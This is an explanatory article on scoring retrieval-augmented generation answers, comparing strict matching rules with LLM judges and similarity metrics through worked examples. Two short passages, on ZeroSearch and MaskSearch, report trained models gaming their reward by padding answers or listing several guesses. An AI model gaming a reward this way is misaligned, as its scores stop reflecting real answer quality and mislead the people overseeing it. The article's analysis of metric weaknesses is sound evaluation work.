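# Model judges and rule-based matching in the evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation: why their scores disagree

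## What is scored when a retrieval system answers a question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a large language model then writes an answer from what the search returned. This lets the model use material that was not in its training data, such as newer pages or, in a firm's chatbot, the firm's own manuals and order records.

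Developers test a retrieval system by asking it questions whose answers they already have and scoring each response against the stored answer. A fixed rule can compare the text of the two answers, or a second language model can judge whether they mean the same thing. On the same responses, the two methods' scores can differ by half a point or by more than thirty points, and explaining the difference requires being clear about what each method measures.

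### From question to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The system it describes searched a copy of Wikipedia, cut into about 21 million passages of 100 words. A trained encoder turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, close to the vectors of questions the passage was likely to answer. The *retriever* encoded each incoming question and fetched the nearest passages, typically five or ten. The *generator*, a language model, read the question and the passages and wrote the answer. Most later systems paste the passages into the model's prompt with an instruction to answer from them.

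The answer may come from the retrieved passages or from what the generator learned in training, its *parametric knowledge*. Lewis and colleagues showed how strongly the passages affect answers by swapping the document collection. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked who held each post. With the collection from the matching year, the system got 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders right. With the wrong year's collection, it got 12% and 4%. But the system also used parametric knowledge. On Natural Questions, a public set of questions with short answers, it was right 11.8% of the time even when none of the passages it had fetched contained the answer, whereas a system that could only copy from its passages would have scored zero.

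A test set for a retrieval system is a list of questions, each with a *reference answer*, the answer stored as correct, and often with the passage that supports it. Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2025) counted 87 such sets in their survey of 63 papers, *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* In their minimal example, the question is "What is the capital of Switzerland?", the passage is "Bern is the capital of Switzerland", and the reference answer is "Bern". The tested system's reply is the *candidate answer*.

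People write some of these sets by hand and have experts check them, but that is slow, and language models now write many of them. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe a careful way to do this with models in *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*. They simulated a shop's catalogue, orders, reviews and customer inquiries. For each question, they picked one piece of evidence, such as a price in a table or a phrase in a review, and had a model write a question about it and a search query to retrieve the answer. They discarded questions whose query failed to run, had two other models check the rest, and chained simple questions into harder ones. Three graduate-level annotators then reviewed the questions, and only those that all three approved went into the final set of 1,680.

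One drawback of public questions is that the model may already know the answers. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* by using questions about invented events. Their four models answered between 1.7% and 4.0% of the questions correctly without documents, and between 53% and 73% with a single relevant document. Most test sets don't rule out prior knowledge this well. However a set is made, the reference is usually one wording of an answer, or sometimes a short list of accepted variants, fixed when someone stored it.

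### Agreement, truth and support

A score called "correctness" can measure whether an answer agrees with the reference, whether it is true, or whether the retrieved passages support it. Many researchers call the last property *faithfulness*. With a good test set and a good retriever, the three properties usually occur together, which is why researchers often use one score for all of them.

They come apart as soon as the world moves on. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, give the question "What is the most populated country in the world?" In SelfAware, a test set released in 2023, the reference is still China, although India has since overtaken it. Now suppose that a RAG system answers this question, and that its retriever may return either an old page that puts China first or a current one that puts India first:

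| Candidate | Retrieved page | Agrees with the reference | True | Supported by the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | old | yes | no | yes |
| China | current | yes | no | no |
| India | old | no | yes | no |
| India | current | no | yes | yes |

The system in the last row gets no credit even though it did everything right, while the one in the first row gets full credit for repeating an outdated fact from an outdated page. A stricter matching rule or a more capable model judge would not fix this as long as it scores answers against the reference.

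Jiang and colleagues searched five popular test sets for questions whose answers can change over time, used an automatic web look-up to find the current answers, and found that between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions were out of date by July 2025. The shares don't cover the rest of each set, and the look-up was right in only about 90% of the cases checked by hand. GPT-4o mini, one of the models they tested, was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the set.

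An answer can also be supported by the retrieved evidence and still disagree with the reference. Choi and colleagues ran ten models on their retail questions, producing 16,800 answers, and had an independent judge check each answer against the evidence the system had retrieved, without seeing the reference. They found that 42.0% of the answers were both correct by the reference and supported, and 32.4% were neither. Another 24.7% were supported but wrong, and a high faithfulness score would not reveal these errors. One likely cause is that the search returns the wrong product or seller and the model accurately reports what it found.

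Only 0.9% of the answers were correct without support, largely because no model could have memorised the records of a simulated shop. The figure can be much higher on public questions. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted questions by whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer them, and found that the leading models of that year answered 35% to 62% correctly when the passages did not. They attribute most of this to knowledge from training, and the rest to factors such as yes/no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

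*PageRecall* (2026) asked questions about scientific papers and used an auditing model to check each answer against the pages it cited. Among the multiple-choice answers, 15 of the 16 that lacked support were correct, as were 22 of the 25 that had it. Forty-one answers are too few to rank the two groups, but treating support and correctness as the same property, and so withholding every unsupported answer, would have cut accuracy from 90% to 54%.

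Some evaluations therefore report two numbers. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) has one score for correctness against the reference and another for faithfulness, which it defines as whether at least one retrieved passage backs each claim in the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use "faithfulness" only for whether the model relied on the document it cites, as opposed to writing an answer first and attaching a plausible citation afterwards. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiment failed that test, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the share at about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. The first sense is the one that matters for scoring, and it is easier to judge because a reader can compare the passage with the answer.

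### Two scores and four outcomes

A *strict metric* is a fixed rule that compares the text of a candidate answer with that of a reference answer. The simplest, exact match, gives a point only when the two are identical, usually ignoring minor differences such as capitalization and punctuation. Rerunning a strict metric on the same answers gives the same score.

A *soft score* is a trained model's estimate of how close the candidate and reference are in meaning, given as a yes or no, a grade or a number. Today it most often comes from an *LLM judge*, a language model that is given the question and the reference and prompted to grade the candidate. The judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) return 0, 2 or 4 for no, partial or exact alignment, while the one that Ross and colleagues used returns only "correct" or "incorrect".

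Either kind can err in two directions. A *false rejection* is a correct answer that the metric marks wrong, and a *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that it marks correct. "Correct" here has to mean correct in fact, as a careful and informed person would find, since otherwise the reference could never be at fault. With a strict rule and a yes-or-no judge side by side, each answer falls into one of four boxes:

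| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule accepts** | Both are right, or both made a false acceptance | The rule made a false acceptance, or the judge made a false rejection |
| **Rule rejects** | The judge made a false acceptance, or the rule made a false rejection | Both are right, or both made a false rejection |

When a rule and a model judge disagree, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. They can also both be wrong when they agree. If the reference answer is "China" but the correct answer is "India", both would always accept "China" and reject "India".

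The boxes also explain what a gap between two average scores consists of. Answers that both accept add equally to each score and cancel out, which leaves:

judge's score − rule's score = (answers only the judge accepts − answers only the rule accepts) ÷ all answers

Ross and colleagues published the counts for exact match and their judge on 171,228 answers. The judge alone accepted 32.0% of them and exact match alone accepted none, so the judge's score was 32 points higher. The judge's instructions were to accept an answer that contains the reference along with other information and, in cases of doubt, any answer in which the reference appears. An exact match contains the reference by definition, so the zero mostly shows that the judge followed its prompt, and it doesn't prove that the judge is never too harsh. Under the same instructions, the judge would also accept some wrong answers that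 happen to include the right words, so the 32 points may not all be correct answers that exact match missed. The counts alone don't show how many of them are wrong.

At the other extreme, Choi and colleagues compared their judge with rules tailored to each type of answer (numbers, dates, sets and names) on 10,890 short answers. The average score was 46.8% under the rules and 47.3% under the judge. It is far more likely that the two rarely disagreed than that they disagreed often and the disagreements cancelled out, since the gap stayed under one point for every type of answer. However, the averages alone are compatible with both.

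*VersionRAG* (2025) shows why somebody has to read the answers. The paper presents a system for documents that exist in several versions, and its evaluation compared an LLM judge with a second trained model, which accepted an answer only if it and the reference answer each followed from the other. Both are soft scores, but the second is much stricter. Of 17,377 answers about software, the judge accepted 4,521 that the stricter test rejected, and the stricter test accepted 405 that the judge rejected, a gap of nearly 24 points in acceptance rate. The paper comments that "Stricter is not more accurate". The researchers graded 306 answers by hand, without seeing the verdicts or which system had written each answer, and estimated that the judge was wrong on 2.5% of the answers it accepted and 5.5% of those it rejected. The sample is small and the margins are wide. But at that error rate, even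 if the judge had accepted all 17,377 answers, it would have been wrong on only about 430, less than a tenth of the 4,521 that it accepted and the stricter test rejected. In that case, the stricter test's mistakes account for most of the gap. With a different judge or different questions, the judge could as easily be the one at fault.

### Six answers to one question

A case small enough to work by hand makes the differences between metrics easier to see. Take a file-sharing service with a help page, and a test set in which the question is "What is the upload limit?" and the reference is "50 MB". Six systems reply:

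- (A) "50 MB"
- (B) "The upload limit is 50 MB."
- (C) "50 megabytes"
- (D) "500 MB"
- (E) "50 MB on the free plan, 200 MB on the paid plan"
- (F) "The limit is not 50 MB"

A repeats the reference character for character. B puts it into a sentence, C spells out the unit, and D differs from the reference by a single zero. E contains the reference and a second figure, and makes the limit depend on a plan that neither the question nor the reference mentions. F also contains the reference, but in a statement that denies it.

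## Strict matching against a reference answer

Many of the strict metrics that developers apply to retrieval systems come from a reading test. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question was a *span*, a stretch of text that a worker highlighted in the article. Systems also had to pick a span from the same paragraph, so a correct answer would usually share most of its words with the reference, and comparing the two strings was a reasonable way to grade it. Researchers kept the metrics when they moved on to systems that write their own answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still reports SQuAD's two metrics, exact match and token F1, alongside scores from a model judge.

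### Normalisation and exact match

Before comparing two strings, a strict metric usually *normalises* them, removing differences that rarely matter. Hugging Face's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset* lowercases the text, deletes punctuation, removes the words "a", "an" and "the", and then collapses extra spaces. Candidate B, "The upload limit is 50 MB.", becomes "upload limit is 50 mb", and the reference becomes "50 mb".

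*Exact match* then gives 1 if the normalised strings are identical and 0 otherwise. Only candidate A gets the point.

Normalisation occasionally deletes something that matters. The script removes decimal points, so a system that answers "35" when the reference is "3.5" gets an exact match despite being wrong by a factor of ten. It also removes articles, which turns "Vitamin A" into "vitamin" and leaves nothing of the blood type "A". Breck, Burger and colleagues warn in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* that a scorer which lowercases an answer and then drops common words will discard "IN", the postal abbreviation for Indiana and a valid answer to "Where is South Bend?"

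Many test sets store several references for a question. The SQuAD script compares the candidate with each one and keeps the highest score. If the file-sharing test set also listed "50 megabytes", candidate C would match exactly. A new reference can raise a score but never lower it, so a longer list reduces false rejections. It also increases false acceptances if somebody adds a wrong variant.

### Containment

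A *containment match* only requires the reference to appear somewhere in the candidate. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which tested models on questions about little-known people and things, counted an answer as correct if any part of it was identical to any of the references. This rule accepts candidates A, B, E and F. It correctly accepts the full sentence in B, but it also accepts F, "The limit is not 50 MB", because it ignores the words around the match.

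A rule that matches characters rather than whole words would accept "250 MB" when the reference answer is "50 MB", because the first string contains the second. When a question has several required answers, some researchers give partial credit. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (2024) has an example with three reference answers, "Pacific Ocean", "Gulf of California" and "Sea of Cortez", in which a response that contains two of them scores 2/3.

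That paper calls its metric "exact match", and so does *KARLA* (2026), which also checks only whether the reference appears in the output. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone which rule produced a score. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains models to search, presumably used containment too. When the researchers rewarded the model for exact match during training, it began to write very long answers that were more likely to include the right one. Under a true exact match, the extra words would have lost it the reward.

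### Token precision, recall and F1

Exact match and containment are all or nothing. *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It splits each normalised string at the spaces into *tokens*, here simply words and numbers, and ignores their order. It then counts the tokens that the two strings share:

precision = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the candidate

recall = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the reference

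F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the candidate has extra words, and recall falls when it lacks some of the reference's words. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives a simpler form:

F1 = 2 × shared tokens ÷ (tokens in the candidate + tokens in the reference)

For candidate B, the normalised strings have five tokens and two tokens, and they share two, so F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. A repeated token counts only as often as it occurs in both strings. Candidate E has "MB" twice and the reference has it once, so it counts once. E has ten tokens after normalisation, which makes its F1 4/12. The scores of all six candidates are:

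| Candidate | Correct? | Exact match | Containment | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "50 MB" | yes | 1 | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| B: "The upload limit is 50 MB." | yes | 0 | 1 | 2/5 | 2/2 | 0.57 |
| C: "50 megabytes" | yes | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| D: "500 MB" | no | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| E: "50 MB on the free plan, 200 MB on the paid plan" | depends on the help page | 0 | 1 | 2/10 | 2/2 | 0.33 |
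| F: "The limit is not 50 MB" | no | 0 | 1 | 2/5 | 2/2 | 0.57 |

F1 gives the correct C the same score as the wrong D, and the correct B the same score as the wrong F, so no pass mark can separate the correct answer from the wrong one in either pair. E scores lowest, even though it may be the most useful answer if the help page does list two plans. A seventh system that answered "50MB", without the space, would score zero, since "50mb" is a single token that matches neither "50" nor "mb".

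An average score can be accurate even when some of the individual scores are wrong. Suppose the help page supports E, so that four of the six candidates are correct. Containment also accepts four, but it wrongly rejects C and wrongly accepts F. These two errors cancel out, so its average is exactly right.

Token F1 penalizes a wrongly added "not" less as the reference gets longer. *MAGMA* (2026), which presents a memory system for AI agents, gives the example of the answer "not compatible with Mac" for the reference "compatible with Mac". The answer contains all three reference tokens and one extra, so F1 is 6/7, or 0.86. In general, putting "not" in front of a reference of n tokens gives an F1 of 2n/(2n + 1), which is 0.95 for ten tokens. Correct answers can score much lower. The paper's example of "5 (extracted from JSON)" for "5" scores only 0.4, and "inexpensive" for "cheap" scores 0.

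F1 is also computed in different ways. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* strips punctuation and articles for exact match, but describes computing F1 on lowercased strings split at spaces, without mentioning any stripping. Following that description literally would lower B's score from 0.57 to 0.25, because "the" would count as a sixth token in the candidate and "mb." with its full stop would no longer match "mb".

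Some evaluations drop precision and report token recall alone. Breck and colleagues used a form of recall in Qaviar, an early automatic scorer that reduced words to their stems, discarded common ones and accepted an answer if it contained enough of the words in an answer key. They tested it on 37,927 answers from the 1999 question-answering round of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which human assessors had already marked. Qaviar agreed with the assessors on 93% to 95% of the answers, depending on the pass mark. This agreement is less impressive given that about 85% of the answers were wrong, so a scorer that rejected everything would have agreed about 85% of the time, and that the annotator who wrote the key had consulted the systems' answers. Breck and colleagues point out that recall without precision is justified only when answers have roughly the same length, as they did at TREC,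 which capped them at 50 or 250 bytes.

*MaskSearch* (2025) used token recall, with no cap on answer length, as the reward for training a model to search, and the model learned to pad its answers with irrelevant text. When the researchers added a length penalty, the answers became shorter, but the model began listing several possible answers in the space it had.

### Patterns and tolerances

A *regular expression* is a pattern that describes a set of strings, so one reference can cover many spellings. For the upload limit, a suitable pattern is `\b50\s?(MB|megabytes?)\b`, which matches "50" at the start of a number or word, then an optional space, then "MB", "megabyte" or "megabytes". A case-insensitive search for this pattern accepts A, B, C, E and F, as well as "50MB", and rejects "500 MB" and "250 MB". C now passes, but so does F, because the pattern also ignores the word "not". If the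 pattern had to match the whole answer, only A and C would pass.

The TREC questions have answer keys of this kind. *Joint Passage Ranking for Diverse Multi-Answer Retrieval* (2021) quotes one, `Long Island|New\s?York|Roosevelt Field`, where the upright bar means "or". The pattern accepts different spellings of one answer as well as different answers that are equally acceptable, but somebody had to think of each of them, and an answer that nobody foresaw fails. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested seven newer systems on 444 TREC questions and found that scores from the patterns were still 9.9 points lower, on average, than scores from human graders.

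Numbers require a different kind of loose matching. Breck and colleagues read 72 answers on which Qaviar and the assessors disagreed, and judged that Qaviar was clearly at fault in 38. Half of those involved numbers or dates. Comparing text alone does not show that "10%" and "ten percent" are equal, or that "1.39 billion" is close enough to "1.4 billion".

*Numeric tolerance* handles the second problem by extracting the number from the candidate and accepting it if it is close enough to the reference:

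|candidate − reference| ≤ t × |reference|

With t at 1%, a reference of 50 accepts anything from 49.5 to 50.5. Units need a separate check, or "50 GB" would pass. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), which trains a model to use chemistry software, only 57% of the numbers that the model reported were identical to the stored values, but 92% were within 1% of them. Most of the numbers that exact matching rejected were therefore very close.

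The right tolerance depends on what the number stands for. A 1% margin around the year 1985 is almost twenty years on each side, so it would accept 1970. A count that is off by one is usually wrong. *MoNaCo* (2025), a set of questions whose answers draw on dozens of documents, instructs a model judge to allow a margin of 1 to 5.5 percentage points on numerical questions. Model judges can therefore apply a tolerance too, but only a fixed rule guarantees that every answer gets the same margin.

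### What strict metrics do well

A strict metric is a fixed rule, so anyone with the answers, the references and the script can reproduce a published result years later, at almost no cost and without access to a particular model. The score changes between runs only if the answers change, so developers can rely on it when checking whether an edit helped. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) keeps token F1 as its main metric and uses a model judge only as a check, because judges can have their own biases.

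An exact match is also rarely wrong if the reference is correct, apart from occasional collisions such as "3.5" and "35". Matches under looser rules are less reliable. Of the 5,027 TREC answers that contained every word Qaviar checked for, the human assessors rejected 548, or 11%. Breck and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to answers that were relevant to the question but didn't answer it. One question asked who had fired a council employee, and the correct answer was Bruce Henderson. A system returned a passage that said she had been fired and mentioned "Henderson's top assistant", but didn't say who had fired her.

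*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) used exact string matching instead of a model judge to train search agents, for reasons that fairly summarize when matching works. The stored answers were short names with little ambiguity, the comparison took almost no compute, and plausible-sounding text could not earn the reward. The choice of text to search still mattered. When the researchers looked for the correct names in everything the agent had produced or retrieved, many failed attempts scored well because a name had appeared in a search result the agent didn't use. An answer that quotes long stretches of its retrieved passages can also pass a check that only looks for the reference answer somewhere in the text.

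### What the rules assume

These advantages depend on short answers, a complete list of accepted variants and a correct reference. Even SQuAD did not fully meet these conditions. Each of its test questions had at least three human answers, and Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one against the others to measure human performance. People got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", which have an F1 of 0.67. People have less choice in how to word a name than a longer phrase, and on a separate portion of the questions, human F1 was 95.4% for people's names and 82.4% for verb phrases.

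A complete list of variants is hard to write even for short answers. In *Quasar* (2017), human testers lost points for typing "0" when the reference was "zero". Kamalloo and colleagues cite a question about Beijing's former name, for which the list included "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also correct. English normalisation rules can fit other languages poorly, and those languages may have more variants to cover. For *LORAXBENCH*, Aji and Cohn (2025) had the same texts translated into formal and casual Javanese, and about 41% of the distinct words in the formal version never occur in the casual one. They count an answer as correct if it contains the reference, and note that this may be too strict.

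A RAG system tends not to meet the first two conditions, because its generator writes an answer instead of copying a span. Asked about the upload limit, it will tend to reply with something like B. If a candidate of n tokens contains the whole two-token reference, its F1 is 4/(n + 2), so any correct answer longer than six tokens scores below the wrong answer "500 MB". A correct thirty-token reply scores 0.125. Because extra length lowers the score even when the answer is no worse, F1 can also distort comparisons between systems.

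Asking models for short answers only partly solves the problem. Ross and colleagues told their models to give the shortest correct answer possible, and exact match still scored far below their judge. In *Scalable RAG*, Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract the final answer from each response before applying exact match and F1. This would turn B into "50 MB". On 150 questions about companies' financial filings, one version of their system scored 20.7% on exact match and 38.1% on F1, against 75.6% from a model judge that read the same extracted answers. The judge could give partial credit and may have been too generous, so the gap doesn't measure how many correct answers exact match rejected. But answer length alone can't explain a 55-point gap that remains after extraction. Extraction also brings a model back into the scoring, and its mistakes affect the "strict"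 score.

Retrieval adds a source of variation that SQuAD did not have, because in SQuAD the reference and the candidate came from the same paragraph. A RAG system may find its answer on a different page from the one the reference is based on, and faithfully copy that page's wording of the limit, such as "50 megabytes" or "0.05 GB".

A reference answer can be wrong no matter how the system phrases its own answer. Kamalloo and colleagues found some that were wrong from the start, and others go out of date, as the one for the world's most populated country did.

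## Soft scores: similarity, graded rubrics and model judges

Soft scores compare meanings, so they can accept "50 megabytes" when the reference is "50 MB". They range from a single similarity number to a verdict from a language model given half a page of instructions. Two soft scores can disagree as much as a soft score and a strict one, as happened in the VersionRAG evaluation.

### Two senses of "soft"

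The word "soft" covers two properties that are easy to confuse. A score can tolerate different wording, so that a correct answer passes however the system phrases it. It can also give partial credit, so that a partly right answer earns something between 0 and 1. A score can have either property without the other:

| | All or nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Compares words | exact match | token F1 |
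| Compares meanings | a judge that says yes or no | a judge that grades on a scale |

Token F1 gives partial credit but is strict about wording, so it scores "inexpensive" at zero when the reference answer is "cheap". A yes-or-no judge would normally accept "inexpensive", but it can't give half a point to an answer that names half of what the question asked for. From here on, "soft score" means a score in the bottom row.

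Comparing scores from opposite corners of this table mixes the effects of the two properties. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to keep notes on long conversations and answer questions from them. Its answers averaged 50.6 on token F1, and a yes-or-no judge accepted 81.0% of them. F1 is a graded score, so the 30-point gap is not the share of correct answers that F1 rejected. Candidate B, the correct full sentence, would score 0.57 on F1 and 1 from the judge, while the wrong candidate D would score 0.50 and 0. Counting the answers that only one side accepts explains a gap only when both scores are yes-or-no.

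### Embedding similarity and BERTScore

The simplest soft score reuses the machinery of retrieval. An encoder turns the candidate and the reference into vectors, or *embeddings*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (c · r) ÷ (‖c‖ × ‖r‖)

Here c and r are the two vectors, c · r is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖c‖ and ‖r‖ are their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Metrics overview*, the documentation of the evaluation library RAGE4j, defines the library's "Semantic Similarity" metric this way.

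Embeddings tend to capture a text's topic better than its exact values. "50 MB" and "500 MB" appear in similar sentences, so an encoder that learned from such sentences is likely to place them close together. In *From Issues to Insights*, Pöttgen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a system that explains a messaging platform's behaviour from its developers' issue reports. They considered word-overlap and embedding metrics but rejected both, because these often penalized valid paraphrases and missed errors such as a file limit of "500MB" where "50MB" was correct.

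They report no scores for that pair. Token F1 can miss such an error, just as it misses an added "not", because one wrong token lowers the score of a long sentence only slightly. An embedding would probably treat paraphrases better, but it compresses the whole sentence into one vector, and one extra zero may change that vector very little.

A similarity is a number, and a developer who wants a verdict has to choose a cut-off, τ:

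accept the candidate if similarity ≥ τ, otherwise reject it

Suppose an encoder gave the correct answer, "50 megabytes", a similarity of 0.88 to the reference and the wrong answer, "500 MB", a similarity of 0.93. These figures are invented, but the method could produce them. A cut-off of 0.90 would reject the correct answer and accept the wrong one, 0.85 would accept both, and 0.95 would reject both. No cut-off gets both answers right, because the wrong one scores higher.

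Even when similarity scores rank answers correctly, the pass rate depends on the cut-off. Three answers with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.7, but their pass rate is 33% with a cut-off of 0.8, 67% with 0.6 and 100% with 0.4. Raising the cut-off produces more false rejections and fewer false acceptances. The right cut-off depends on the encoder and the kind of answer, so one that works for names may be useless for quantities.

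*BERTScore* compares the two texts token by token instead of as wholes. A language model gives each token a vector that depends on the words around it, and the metric matches each token to the most similar token in the other text. For a candidate with tokens c₁ to cₘ and a reference with tokens r₁ to rₙ:

precision = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(cⱼ, rᵢ)

recall = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(cⱼ, rᵢ)

BERTScore combines the two into an F1 by the same formula as token F1, so the only change is that it measures how similar words are instead of checking whether they are identical. It gives "megabytes" credit for being close to "MB", as a developer would want, but it also gives "500" credit for being close to "50". If both pairs had a similarity of 0.8 and every other token matched perfectly, C and D would each score 0.9 instead of the 0.5 they get under token F1, so the right answer and the wrong one would still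 tie. Pöttgen and colleagues list BERTScore among the metrics they dropped.

### Models trained to compare answers

Another approach is to train a model on the grading decision itself. An *answer-equivalence* model takes the question, the reference and the candidate, and returns a probability p that the two answers are equivalent. It learns from pairs of answers that people have labelled as equivalent or not, and it accepts a candidate when p reaches a cut-off such as 0.5. With enough suitable examples, it can learn that changing a number matters and that changing the spelling of a unit doesn't. Unlike a plain similarity score, it also uses the question, which can affect whether an answer is acceptable. "The 1980s" could be a full answer to one question and a vague answer to another, even if the reference is "1985" for both.

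*Entailment* models estimate something narrower, namely whether one statement must be true if another is. The two answers first have to become full statements, such as "The upload limit is 50 MB". An ideal model would then give these results:

| Candidate: "The upload limit is ..." | Entails the reference | Follows from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "50 megabytes" | yes | yes |
| "50 MB per file, on every plan" | yes | no |
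| "under 100 MB" | no | yes |
| "500 MB" | no | no |

What the test accepts therefore depends on the direction of entailment. If the candidate only has to entail the reference, extra detail passes and vague answers fail. These results are reversed if the reference only has to entail the candidate. VersionRAG used a stricter test that required entailment in both directions, so a correct answer could fail because of one additional fact. A retrieval system that adds a helpful condition from its source would often fail this test.

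### Judges that say yes or no

An LLM judge needs no labelled examples, because the developer writes the grading rules in a prompt. The prompt that Ross and colleagues used starts by telling the model that it is an expert evaluator. It then lists the circumstances in which an answer is correct and those in which it is incorrect, and ends with spaces for the question, the candidate and the accepted answers. The model replies with one word, and the score is a simple share:

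score = answers marked correct ÷ all answers

Yan and colleagues ask the model judge for one sentence of reasoning and then a label, while Ross and colleagues allow only the label. Both prompts produce a binary score, which is easy to compare with exact match, but the judge has to mark a nearly right answer as either right or wrong.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer, because a language model normally picks each word at random from the likely ones. A setting called *temperature* controls this randomness, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word. Ross and colleagues ran their judge at 0. *KVFocus* (Zhang, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on speeding up retrieval systems by reusing earlier computation, did the equivalent and graded each answer once. Pöttgen and colleagues set their judge to 0.3 and averaged the results of several runs. Removing the randomness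 makes a judge's verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct, and a different model with the same prompt may still reach different verdicts.

### Judges that grade on a scale

A graded judge is soft in both senses. The *Answer Accuracy* metric in Ragas, a widely used evaluation library, is a compact example. As Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* page describes it, a model rates the agreement between response and reference as 0 (inaccurate, or about something else), 2 (partial) or 4 (exact). A second prompt repeats the question with the response and the reference in each other's place. Ragas divides each rating by 4 and takes the mean:

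Answer Accuracy = ½ × (S₁/4 + S₂/4) = (S₁ + S₂) ÷ 8

*Judge's Verdict* explains that the texts are swapped because a judge may favour one for its position in the prompt, and averaging over both orders offsets that. If one of the two ratings is in an unusable form, Ragas keeps the other, so a few scores in a large evaluation may rest on a single rating.

Besides cancelling a bias, the swap affects the score when one answer contains more than the other. Take candidate E, "50 MB on the free plan, 200 MB on the paid plan". With "50 MB" as the reference, a judge might give E a 4 because it includes everything it should. With E as the reference, "50 MB" is only half of the answer and might get a 2, which would make the final score 0.75. The final score can also hide disagreement between the two ratings. It has only five possible values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a 0.5 can come from two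 partial matches, each rated 2, or from contradictory ratings of 4 and 0.

Zhang and colleagues use five levels in a single prompt. A fully correct answer gets 1, one with a minor omission 0.75, a partly correct one 0.5, one with only a small correct fragment 0.25, and a wrong or contradictory one 0. The prompt tells the judge not to default to middle scores, presumably because models tend to choose them when uncertain. In the same call, the judge also returns a yes or no on whether the two answers are equivalent and a reason of under 30 words.

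Pöttgen and colleagues ran the same prompt with two scales, one scoring 0 or 1 and the other 0, 5 or 10, and used the finer scale to find borderline cases that the coarser one had forced to one side. Such cases can change an average considerably. If 60 of 100 answers are fully right, 20 are half right and 20 are wrong, a judge that gives half marks reports 70%. A yes-or-no judge could report anything from 60% to 80%, depending on how it rounds the half-right answers, even if it assesses every answer correctly. Giving half marks is also a choice, and not always a good one, because half of a dosage instruction may do more harm than no answer.

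### Splitting answers into claims

A long answer can be right on one point and wrong on another, and a single grade doesn't show which. Claim-based methods have a model break the answer and the reference into short statements and then check them against each other. In Ragas' *Answer correctness* documentation, true positives (TP) are statements in both texts, false positives (FP) are statements only in the answer, and false negatives (FN) are statements only in the reference. The factual score is

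F1 = TP ÷ (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

This is token F1 computed over statements instead of words. In the documentation's example, the reference is "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" and the answer is "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879". The year is a true positive, Spain a false positive and Germany a false negative, so F1 is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5.

In the upload limit example, the method correctly gives candidate F, "The limit is not 50 MB", a score of 0 because it has no statement in common with the reference. Token F1 gave it 0.57. Candidate E has one statement that matches the reference and one that the reference lacks, so it scores 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. That is twice its token F1, but it still loses a third of the mark for a figure that may be correct.

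Ragas then mixes the factual score with the embedding similarity of the two texts:

Answer Correctness = w × F1 + (1 − w) × similarity

Users set the weights, and the documentation page gives no defaults, so a published Answer Correctness score is hard to interpret unless the weights are reported with it. Suppose the two sentences about Einstein have a similarity of 0.9. The answer that puts his birth in Spain scores 0.60 with three quarters of the weight on facts and 0.70 with equal weights. Ragas also lets users round the result to 0 or 1 at a threshold, and with a threshold of 0.5 this answer would count as correct under either weighting.

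The similarity term also reintroduces the weakness of embeddings. "500 MB" shares no statement with the reference, but with a similarity of 0.9 it would still score 0.23 or 0.45 under the same two weightings. The similarity term can also lower the score of a correct answer. In another example from the documentation, two sentences that differ only in "Jan" and "January" get a score of 0.95. If the model matched every statement, the missing 0.05 came from the similarity term. RAGE4j's overview describes its metric of the same name as an F1 score alone.

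Answer Correctness takes three calls to a language model, two to split the texts into statements and one to sort the statements, while Answer Accuracy takes two. But with Answer Correctness, a developer can see which statements lowered the score. The score also depends on the model's judgement about how to split the texts. If the model had treated "born in 1879 in Germany" as one statement, the answer with Spain would have scored 0 on facts instead of 0.5.

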